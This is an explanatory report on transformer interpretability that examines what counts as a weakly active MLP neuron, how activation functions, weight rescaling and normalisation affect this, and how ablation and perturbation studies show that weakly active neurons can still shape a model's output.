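# Weakly active neurons that a transformer's computation depends on, and how to find them

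## Neurons and activations in a transformer

A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. For each piece of text the model processes, every neuron produces one number, its activation. People who study the inner workings of these models often take a large activation as the sign that a neuron is doing something, and set the weakly active neurons aside. This shortcut would miss any neuron that activates weakly but whose removal would change the model's output. Whether such neurons exist depends on how a neuron computes its activation and on how one scores the output.

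### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, process each position separately and contain the neurons.

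Each layer computes a vector and adds it to the one it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

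A neuron can therefore affect the output in two ways. It affects the logits directly, because its contribution is still in the sum when the unembedding acts on it, and indirectly, because later layers compute their own outputs from a stream that includes that contribution. Neurons in the last MLP layer have only the direct effect, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the logits depend on each of their activations through a simple linear function. However, every layer normalises the stream before using it, which includes dividing the vector by a measure of its own spread, so the effect of a contribution also depends partly on the size of everything else in the stream.

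### What one neuron computes

In this report, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, which takes in the residual stream at one position and outputs one number. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses the same definition. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word more loosely, for any single dimension of any component's output.

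In the plain version of the layer, the output y for a stream vector x is

y = W_down( f(W_up x) )

Each row of the matrix W_up belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies that row with x, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a single number, the pre-activation. The nonlinear function f turns the pre-activation into the activation. Each neuron also owns one column of W_down, its output vector, and the activation multiplies that column. So one can rewrite the layer's output as a sum over its n neurons, with a for an activation and w for an output vector:

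y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each term is one neuron's write, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Suppose a layer had three neurons, with activations 2, 0 and −0.1 and output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first would write (2, 0), the second nothing, and the third (0, −0.1), so the layer would add (2, −0.1) to the stream. Real layers are much wider. Elhage and colleagues say they typically have four neurons per dimension of the stream.

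This decomposition is also the reason for studying neurons one by one. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. This does not work inside an MLP layer, because the function f acts on each neuron separately. An individual neuron is therefore at least a candidate for a meaningful unit.

Most recent models use a gated layer, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

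y = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here SiLU is a particular choice of nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The neuron computes one number from its row of W_gate and passes it through SiLU, computes a second number from its row of W_up and leaves it as it is, and multiplies the two. The product is the activation. (The names are a trap. As Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, note, the matrix in front of the nonlinearity is W_up in a plain layer and W_gate in a gated one. "Pre-activation" means the number that goes into the nonlinearity in both cases.)

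*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced the gated design for transformers. Shazeer compared several gated layers with plain ones, cutting the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third to offset the extra matrix and keep parameter counts equal. The gated layers predicted held-out text slightly better, though Shazeer offers no explanation for the improvement. The version with SiLU, known as SwiGLU, was later used in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma models use a variant with GELU in place of SiLU.

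A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative. If the gate's pre-activation is 3 and the second number is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, observe that flipping the signs of both a neuron's W_up weights and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation can therefore be interpreted only together with the output vector, and "weak" has to mean close to some reference value, on either side of it.

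### Three activation functions

The nonlinear function determines what an inactive neuron looks like. Almost all the models in this literature use one of three functions. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes each one as the input t multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that never decreases as t increases.

For ReLU, the oldest of the three, the factor is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. For GELU, it is Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives this factor by averaging the output of a unit that randomly keeps or drops its input and is more likely to keep larger inputs. For SiLU, also called Swish, the factor is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

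| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU behave similarly for positive inputs. For negative inputs, ReLU gives exactly zero, while GELU and SiLU give negative numbers. As the input becomes more negative, both GELU and SiLU fall to a minimum and then rise back towards zero. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) sets the derivative to zero to find GELU's minimum, which is about −0.17 at an input near −0.75. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28 at an input near −1.28, according to Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. The two dips have nearly the same shape at different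 scales, because GELU is approximately t·σ(1.702t), where σ is the sigmoid (Hendrycks and Gimpel), and this is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.702 in both directions.

A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation writes nothing, so "off" has an exact meaning for it, whereas a GELU or SiLU neuron almost always writes at least a little. GELU and SiLU are also not monotonic, so quite different pre-activations can produce the same small activation. For example, GELU gives about −0.046 at both −2 and −0.1, and someone who records only the activation can't distinguish the two.

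In a plain GELU layer, no activation can fall below −0.17. A gated layer has no such limit, because it multiplies the activation function's output by a second number. For example, SiLU turns a gate pre-activation of −1 into −0.269, and if the second number is 4, the activation is −1.08.

### Scoring the output, gradients and ablation

To claim that the output depends on a neuron, one has to put a number on the output. Four measures recur:

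- The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. For a sense of scale, Shazeer's whole gain from replacing ReLU with SwiGLU was a fall from 1.677 to 1.636.
- Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.
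- The logit difference is the logit of a correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for instance "Rome" minus "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in".
- The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it usually compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, with no need for a right answer.

Scoring by probability and scoring by logit difference can give different results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that copied MLP outputs from one run of GPT-2 XL into another to find where the model recalls facts. Scoring by probability made the last token of the subject's name look more important, relative to other positions, than scoring by logit difference did.

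A gradient gives the rate at which the chosen measure changes as an activation changes slightly, with the rest of the input fixed. Finding the gradients for all neurons at once takes little computation.

Ablation is a blunter test that replaces a neuron's activation with another value, called the baseline, and runs the rest of the model to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list the usual baselines as zero, the neuron's mean over a dataset, and its value from a run on a different input. They consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. The choice matters because, as Wilam's figures show, one neuron's activation may normally be near 0 and another's near 3. Setting both to zero barely changes the first but moves the second far from anything the later layers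 normally receive. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that raises the loss least, which by construction makes a component look no more important than zero or mean ablation would.

Replacing a neuron's activation a with a baseline b directly changes the residual stream by (b − a) times the neuron's output vector. When a ReLU neuron is off, a baseline of zero therefore changes nothing, but a baseline equal to the neuron's mean activation does change the residual stream, because the mean is positive for any neuron that is ever on.

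As a working definition, a neuron is necessary if ablating it changes the output by more than a stated amount, for stated inputs and a stated baseline. The same definition applies to a group of neurons ablated together. It doesn't settle some cases, such as a model that compensates for the missing neuron, which matter more when interpreting results.

### Reading neurons by their strongest activations

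Researchers usually describe a neuron by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly the neuron activates, and taking whatever the top passages have in common as the concept it represents, as Sajjad and colleagues summarise in their survey. In one early example from the survey, researchers took the top 20 five-word contexts for each neuron and named the concept by hand.

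OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* scaled up the procedure in 2023 by having GPT-4 write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, meaning that, by GPT-4's scoring, they accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the passages where it activates most. The paper acknowledges that a description of the input that activates a neuron does not establish what the neuron does in response. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might promote a capital letter in the next word or increment a count of sentences.

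According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such descriptions, still appears to use this method, picking the top passages and rescaling each token's activation to a range such as 0 to 10. On that scale, a weak activation is close to zero regardless of its effect later in the model. Similarly, for image networks, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) first selects neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is high relative to their median, then interprets them from the images that activate them above a threshold.

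Kong and colleagues trace the habit of ignoring negative activations to ReLU networks, where it made sense because every negative pre-activation became zero and contributed nothing to the output. The habit persisted after models moved to GELU and SiLU, partly because of the view that GELU is "essentially the same activation as a ReLU", which Gerstner and Schütze quote from earlier work. However, Kong and colleagues found that the negative range carries information about grammar. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, in a Llama model, different concepts tend to occupy different bands of a single neuron's activations, with limited overlap, so the top band would reveal only some of them.

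A more basic objection, which also applies to ReLU networks, is that methods based only on activations identify what a neuron responds to but, as Sajjad and colleagues put it, "do not inherently reflect" how much the neuron matters to the model's performance. A neuron's activation is computed from its input, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the model needs the neuron's output. OpenAI cites detecting deception and biased heuristics as a reason to do interpretability research, and someone looking for those would want to know whether a list of the most active neurons can omit ones that the behaviour depends on.

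Whether some weakly active neurons are necessary is a separate question from whether ranking neurons by activation would find them. A neuron could be necessary on a text where it barely activates and still rank high overall because it activates strongly on other texts. A ranking could also miss every such neuron but do little harm if there were only a handful of them.

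## What counts as a low activation

Whether a neuron's activation counts as low depends on what one measures. Suppose someone records four neurons at the same ten tokens. Neuron A has an activation of 0 at nine tokens and 6 at the tenth. Neuron B has 3 at nine tokens and 0 at the tenth. Neuron C has 2 at five tokens and −2 at the other five. Neuron D has 2.9 at five tokens and 3.1 at the other five.

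| Neuron | Mean | Mean ignoring sign | Share of tokens above 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 1.8 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 90% | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.1 |

C has the lowest mean, A is active least often, D varies least, and B looks high on every count except at one token.

### Six senses of "low"

Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on an input x (one token together with the text before it), let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a(x) over a body of text, and let t be some threshold near zero. "Low" can then mean:

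- Small on one input: |a(x)| < t. This holds for neuron A at nine tokens and for neuron B only at the tenth.
- Small on average: the mean of |a(x)| is below t. Some scores use |μ| instead, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Neuron C has μ = 0 although its activation is never smaller than 2 in size.
- Rarely active: |a(x)| > t on only a small share of inputs. Neuron A is the example. Its average is far below B's, but its highest activation is twice B's.
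- Low in variance: σ is small. Neuron D writes nearly the same vector at every token, much as a constant bias would, so its large activation carries little information about the input.
- Negative: a(x) < 0, as for neuron C at half of its tokens. A method that treats every negative value as "off" puts −2 in the same class as 0.
- Below the resting level: a(x) < r, where r is the neuron's typical activation. Neuron B at the tenth token is at 0, and its typical value is 3.

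Whether a neuron is "rarely active" depends on which number one records. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier searches for language-specific neurons count a neuron as active when its gate value is above zero. The gate value is the output of SiLU in a gated layer, before it is multiplied by the second number to give the full activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, gate values are positive about 25% of the time, from 16% in one middle layer to 48% in the last. The full activation is positive 50% of the time in every layer, to within 0.2 percentage points. Counting positive values is therefore somewhat informative for the gate but almost uninformative for the full activation.

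The other is the resting level. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose that a neuron has a "default-mode" activation when the input contains none of the features it responds to. They estimate it by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. Most of the neurons they looked at had roughly symmetric distributions around zero. A minority did not, including one in RoBERTa with two peaks, neither at zero. Such a neuron's mean activation can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes. However, these neurons were inside attention layers, which have no activation function like GELU or SiLU, so the proportions may be quite different for MLP neurons.

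### The scale of an activation is partly arbitrary

Every sense of "low" that compares an activation with a fixed threshold has a further problem, which is that the same model can have large or small activations depending on how its weights divide up the work. Take one neuron in a gated layer. Let g and u be its rows of W_gate and W_up, and w its output vector. Its write is

a(x)w = SiLU(g·x) (u·x) w

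Now divide u by a constant c and multiply w by c:

SiLU(g·x) ((u/c)·x) (cw) = SiLU(g·x) (u·x) w

Dividing a neuron's activation a(x) by c and multiplying its output weights by c leaves its write to the residual stream unchanged for every possible input, so everything that later layers compute from it is unchanged too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves this for any positive c.

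For example, the earlier neuron has a gate pre-activation of 3, a second number of −2 and an activation of −5.716. If its output vector is (0.5, 1), it writes (−2.858, −5.716). With c = 100, the second number becomes −0.02 and the output vector becomes (50, 100). The activation is then −0.057, which would count as weak, but the neuron still writes (−2.858, −5.716). A large enough c can bring the activation arbitrarily close to zero.

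The constant can also be negative. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry for any invertible diagonal matrix, so each neuron can have its own nonzero c. Setting c = −1 gives the sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe. The freedom to choose either sign would explain why half of all activations in Llama-3.1-8B are positive. Because c can differ between neurons, rescaling could also give a layer's neurons any ranking by raw magnitude without changing the model's predictions.

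ReLU layers have the same freedom even though they have no gate, as Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, points out. For positive c,

ReLU(t/c) = ReLU(t)/c

so one can divide the neuron's row of W_up (and its bias, if it has one) by c and multiply its output vector by c. A pre-activation of 3 becomes 0.03, the activation goes from 3 to 0.03, and the longer output vector makes up the difference. Negative constants don't work here, because ReLU turns −3 into 0.

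For a plain GELU layer, the trick fails. GELU(t) is t·Φ(t), so after the rescaling the neuron contributes

c·GELU(t/c) = t·Φ(t/c)

times its original output vector. This equals t·Φ(t) for all inputs only if c = 1. With t = 3 and c = 100, the activation is 0.0154, and multiplying by 100 gives 1.54, where the original neuron gave 3.00. With t = −1, the result is −0.50 where the original gave −0.16. As c grows, Φ(t/c) approaches one half and the neuron turns into a linear unit that outputs t/2. The same calculation with SiLU shows why, in a gated neuron, only the row of W_up can absorb the constant and the row of W_gate can't.

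A GELU neuron's activation thus has a definite scale, but it still doesn't measure the neuron's importance, because training can produce a neuron with small activations and a long output vector. Scaling the activations down and the output vector up to compensate after training, however, would change the function.

Shirodkar argues that during training, the popular optimiser Adam drifts along directions that do not affect the loss, such as changes in c. People also change the scale on purpose. Kim lists several methods for storing a model at lower precision that shift scale from one weight matrix to another. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses the rescaling of gated layers to look for versions of the weights that compress into a smaller file. Two copies of a model with identical outputs could therefore yield different lists of weakly active neurons.

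The imbalance may be mild in ordinary public models, however. Kim measured it for paired attention matrices in eight of them and found that rescaling with a constant between 0.837 and 1.077 gave both matrices in a pair the same norm. These figures are for whole matrices, and a matrix norm sums over many neurons, so single MLP neurons could be much further out of balance.

### Two corrections, and what each leaves out

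The obvious repair is to measure the write rather than the activation. Its length is

|a(x)| · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the output vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constant c cancels. In the example above, the score is 5.716 × 1.118 = 6.39 before the rescaling and 0.05716 × 111.8 = 6.39 after it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, include this norm-weighted magnitude among three scores that use activations without gradients, alongside the raw magnitude and a standardised one. (In their search for groups of neurons that the model's predictions depend on, all three did much worse than scores that use gradients.)

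When a neuron's activations are averaged over inputs, positive and negative values can cancel. To find neurons linked to refusing harmful requests, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, multiply a neuron's average activation μ over a dataset by its output vector w and take the length of the result, |μ| · ‖w‖. Neuron C would score zero, although it writes a vector of length 2‖w‖ at every token. Averaging the lengths instead avoids the cancellation.

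Norm-weighted magnitude ignores the direction of the write. A short vector can matter if later weights are large along its direction, while a long one has no effect if neither the later layers nor the unembedding read from its direction. The measure also ignores the size of the residual stream, which matters because of normalisation. Pochinkov and colleagues note that the stream typically grows exponentially with depth, so a write of a given length is a smaller fraction of the stream in a late layer than in an early one.

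*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) gives some evidence that direction matters. It uses a related product, which multiplies how strongly a neuron responds to small changes in the stream by the length of its output vector. Of four neurons described from a 405-million-parameter model, two changed the logits, and the other two did not, but affected neurons in later layers. In each pair, one neuron ranked in the top sixteen by this product and the other ranked outside it. Four chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that a product of lengths doesn't separate the two roles.

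Norm-weighted magnitude also measures from zero. Neuron B therefore scores zero at the tenth token, the only place where it behaves unusually, and neuron D scores high everywhere even though its output is nearly constant.

Standardising deals with the reference point:

z(x) = (a(x) − μ) / σ

Rescaling divides a(x) and μ by c and σ by |c|, so z changes only in sign, and only if c is negative. Taking |z| removes that difference. Neuron B at the tenth token has z = (0 − 2.7)/0.9 = −3 and neuron A has z = (6 − 0.6)/1.8 = 3, so both are three standard deviations from their means.

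Standardising discards the size of a neuron's effect on the stream. Neurons C and D both have |z| = 1 at every token, but if their output vectors are equally long, C's write differs from its average by 20 times as much as D's. A neuron whose output vector was all zeros could still have a high z. The mean is also a poor estimate of the resting level when a neuron is rarely active. For example, neuron A gets z = −0.33 at the nine tokens where it is off.

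Putting the two corrections together gives a third score,

|a(x) − r| · ‖w‖

This is the length of the difference between the neuron's write and what it would write at its resting level r. Ablating the neuron to r would directly change the stream by a vector of the same length. The table compares the scores at the tenth token, where C's activation is −2 and D's is 3.1. The scores use output vectors of length 1 and the mean as the resting level.

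| Neuron | Norm-weighted magnitude | Standardised, ignoring sign | Distance from resting level, norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The third score seems the most sensible of the three for measuring how much a neuron does on one input, because rescaling doesn't change it and it has a meaning in terms of the residual stream. It still leaves out direction, and it requires choosing r, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline for an ablation.

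### When silence is the signal

Later layers may use the fact that a neuron is quiet, as neuron B at the tenth token suggests. Raw magnitude doesn't reveal this. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a related case, in which a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if introducing that concept into the input lowers the neuron's activation. The paper shows that a network can implement such a neuron by combining a negative weight from a concept detector with positive input that keeps the neuron active otherwise. Its experiments are on image models, including a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds.

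For example, a ReLU neuron might receive a constant input of 3, minus 3 if the concept is present, so its activation a(x) is 3 without the concept and 0 with it. A later ReLU neuron has the pre-activation 2 − a(x), which is −1 without the concept and 2 with it. The later neuron therefore activates only when the concept is present, because the first neuron's activation is then 0.

On an input that contains the concept, the first neuron is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting it to 3, its usual value, turns the later neuron off. So the output depends on the first neuron staying near zero, and ablating it to zero can't detect that.

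*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares how each neuron's gate values are distributed in seven languages and selects neurons for which one language differs from the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method selects 188 neurons for English, mostly because their gate values are lower on English text. The values average +0.05 on English and +0.69 on the other six languages, and 70% of these neurons have a negative mean on English.

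Setting the 188 gate values to zero raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by only 0.011. Setting them to their average on the other languages raised it by 1.466, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. The same contrast appeared in SmolLM3-3B (0.009 against 0.506) and Qwen3-4B (0.013 against 0.564). The older approach of counting positive gate values found 61 English neurons in Llama, and replacing their values in the same way raised the loss by 0.004.

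Any neurons might do this much damage if pushed far enough from their usual values, so the paper's control experiment moved randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Averaged over the seven languages, the loss rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but the control is imperfect because moving two neurons by the same number of standard deviations can change their writes by different amounts, for the reason C and D illustrate.

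The English neurons also show that a neuron's resting level depends on the text used to measure it. Their average gate value over equal amounts of all seven languages is about 0.6, and their values on English text are well below that. Over English text alone, their resting level is close to zero, so they look like neurons that do nothing.

### Three types of weakly active neuron

If a neuron with a low activation matters to the output, it can be of three types.

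A neuron can write weakly on an input and still have a strong downstream effect. The size of its write, |a(x)| · ‖w‖, is small, but later layers respond strongly to the write's direction. One can't identify such a neuron from its activation a(x) and output vector w alone, because the strength of the response depends on the weights of other components.

Another type of low activation is a value away from the neuron's resting level, r. The neuron's write is close to zero, but |a(x) − r| · ‖w‖ is large, as with neuron B and the English neurons. Standardised scores can identify these activations, provided the reference text includes enough inputs on which the neuron is active.

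The remaining type is a rarely active neuron with a small average, like neuron A. Its activation isn't low on the few inputs where it matters, so scoring each input separately will find it, but averaging over a large text may miss it. If a neuron has an activation of 6 at one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.0006. Averaging also hides the damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation raises the loss by 2 at those tokens and nowhere else, the average loss rises by only 0.0002.

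A neuron can belong to more than one of these types. A neuron whose activation is small only because its output vector is long may belong to none of them, because its write isn't weak and a different choice of c would make its activation large.

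## How a small activation can have a large effect

Ablating a neuron moves its activation from its current value a to a baseline b. To a first approximation, the output measure then changes by

effect ≈ (b − a) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is the gradient of the measure with respect to the neuron's activation. A weakly active neuron can matter because the output is very sensitive to it, or because its activation is far from the baseline.

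### A worked example

In this example, three neurons unrelated to those in the earlier tables affect the logit of a correct answer. Neuron A usually rests at an activation of 0 but is now at 4, and it moves the logit by 0.05 per unit. Neuron B also rests at 0 and is now at only 0.1, but it moves the logit by 30 per unit. Neuron C usually rests at 2 but is now at 0, and each unit of its activation lowers the logit by 3.

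| Neuron | Activation | Resting level | Logit change per unit | Effect of setting it to zero | Effect of setting it to its resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 30 | −3 | −3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

Ranking the neurons by activation gives A, B, C, and ranking them by the effect of moving each to its resting level reverses that order. The differences in effect are large. Lowering a token's logit by 0.2 divides its odds against any other token by about 1.2, lowering it by 3 divides them by about 20, and lowering it by 6 divides them by about 400. Setting neurons to zero reveals B but misses C, because C supports the correct answer by staying near zero.

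B's numbers leave open whether its write is small. If its output vector has length 60, B writes a vector of length 6, and only the activation is small. If the output vector has length 1, the write has length 0.1 and the rest of the model must be very responsive to its direction. One can separate the two cases by splitting up the sensitivity:

sensitivity = ‖w‖ × (change in the measure per unit of movement along w)

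The second factor depends on everything that comes after the neuron.

### A limit on the effect

The approximation treats the sensitivity as constant, but it usually changes as the activation moves. The exact effect is the sum of all the small changes on the way from a to b, so it can't exceed the distance times the steepest gradient along the way:

|effect| ≤ |b − a| × (largest |sensitivity| between a and b)

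This is the mean value theorem from calculus. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) uses it in the same way, to turn a bound on the gradient of softmax into a bound on how much its output can change.

If moving a neuron from 0.1 to 0 lowers a logit by 3, the gradient must reach at least 30 somewhere between those two values. It need not be that large at either end. For instance, suppose a later ReLU neuron has the pre-activation 20a − 1, where a is the first neuron's activation, and raises the logit by 3 per unit of its activation. When a falls from 0.1 to 0, the later neuron's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1, so its contribution to the logit falls from 3 to 0.

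Ablating the first neuron to zero thus lowers the logit by 3. The gradient at a = 0.1 is 20 × 3 = 60, which predicts a fall of 6, twice the true effect. The gradient at a = 0 is zero, which predicts that raising the activation to 0.1 would have no effect, but doing so raises the logit by 3. Both changes are within the limit of 0.1 × 60 = 6, but a gradient measured at a single point can overestimate or underestimate the effect.

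### What makes the output sensitive

The threshold example relies on a later neuron that reads the direction w strongly. Leaving normalisation aside, a write of aw shifts a later neuron's pre-activation by a(r·w), where r is that neuron's row of input weights. The shift is large if r is long and points in nearly the same direction as w. Many later neurons can read the same direction, and neurons in still later layers read what those neurons write, so the effect can build up over several layers. The effects can also cancel out if some neurons raise the logit and others lower it.

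Because of normalisation, the effect of a small write depends on the rest of the stream. LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the two usual methods, give the same output for a vector and for ten times that vector, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) derives that the sensitivity of both methods to a fixed change in the input is inversely proportional to the input's scale. A write of length 0.5 at right angles to a stream vector of length 10 turns it by 2.9 degrees, but the same write turns a vector of length 100 by only 0.29 degrees. A short write therefore has a larger effect in an early layer, where the stream vector is usually shorter and more components can still read the write.

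The effect of a neuron's write also depends on its direction. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that LayerNorm shrinks a change to its input more when the change points along that input. A write that only lengthens the residual stream vector mostly disappears when the next layer normalises the vector.

A small change can also have a large effect on attention when scores are nearly equal. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and then copies information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. If two tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5, and raising one score by 0.4 raises its weight to 0.6. If one token is 8 points ahead, cutting its lead by 0.4 lowers its weight by less than 0.0002, a change about 600 times smaller.

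Softmax is most sensitive when two options each hold half the weight, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves. *Echo* (2026) shows that a head whose weight is entirely on one token has a gradient of exactly zero with respect to its query, the vector the head compares with each earlier token to get the scores. Even at its most sensitive, softmax doesn't amplify changes by itself, because a change of length d in the scores moves the weights by at most d/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) estimated values below that limit for the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3. For a tiny write to have a large effect through attention, the head must turn it into a sizeable change in the scores, or the copied information must matter a great deal.

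The softmax at the end of the model behaves the same way. Adding 0.2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.55, but only from 0.990 to 0.992. This is one reason scoring by probability and scoring by logit can give different results.

Finally, a large group of weakly active neurons can be necessary even though no single member is, because their small writes can add up if most of them push in the same direction. To a first approximation, the effect of ablating a group is the sum of the individual effects. If 200 neurons each add 0.05 to a logit, ablating any one of them hardly matters, but ablating them all lowers the logit by 10. If each neuron is instead equally likely to raise or lower the logit by 0.05, ablating them all typically changes it by only about 0.7.

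### Measuring sensitivity by perturbation

One can test how much direction matters by adding vectors of known length to a model's internal state and measuring the change in output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, did this with random vectors in GPT-2. The length of a vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude with direction. A gradient-based estimate, which takes direction into account, predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for smaller vectors. The paper uses this result to motivate a gradient-aware method for finding interpretable directions. (It is unclear exactly where the vectors went in. The text describes them as changes to MLP outputs, while the caption to the results places them in the residual stream.)

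Within each batch, Olmo and colleagues drew vector lengths from a uniform distribution whose standard deviation was half its mean. This gives a 14-fold range, so the weak correlation isn't a result of testing vectors of nearly equal length.

The factor of a thousand doesn't establish that some directions are exceptionally sensitive. To a first approximation, the effect of a vector of a given length is proportional to the cosine of its angle with the gradient. For random vectors in several hundred dimensions, this cosine is usually close to zero and sometimes extremely close. The largest effect among a thousand random directions would therefore typically be more than a thousand times the smallest, even if the output depended linearly on the stream. The measurement is still good evidence that length is a poor guide to effect.

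*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared the effects of adding vectors of equal length to the residual stream in a middle layer of GPT-2 small. Vectors built from the difference between two real states of the residual stream changed the model's predictions more than random vectors did.

They also found a flaw in earlier measurements by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*. Those measurements moved the current state towards another one, which also removed part of the current state. Directions that removed part of the current state had a larger effect, on average, than directions that did not. This is relevant to ablation, which also removes something that later layers would have used.

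*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested newer models by rotating the stream in an early layer towards various directions while keeping its length fixed. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and five other models gave similar results. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. The paper takes medians over 30 short texts, so the ratio should depend less on a single text where the effect happens to be near zero. For that reason, 70 probably indicates how much direction matters better than 1,000 does.

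*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) gives an example measured by the model's answers rather than by distances. In a Qwen model, changing one attention layer's output along a targeted direction repaired 13 of 27 failures, while changes of matched size in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts.

Changing the stream's length has a different effect from changing its direction. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated or rescaled the stream in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, where its length is usually 15 to 25. They moved it the same distance in both cases.

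| Distance moved | Rise in loss from rescaling | Rise in loss from rotating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

At a distance of 1, rotating did about 40 times as much damage as rescaling, which is consistent with LayerNorm largely removing changes in length. The ratio fell at larger distances, probably because the predictions were already close to useless. On a test of subject–verb agreement, however, rescaling did more damage. At a distance of 5, it cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotating cut it to 87.9%. How sensitive a model is to changes in a given direction therefore depends on which output is measured. It also depends on the architecture, since Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm.

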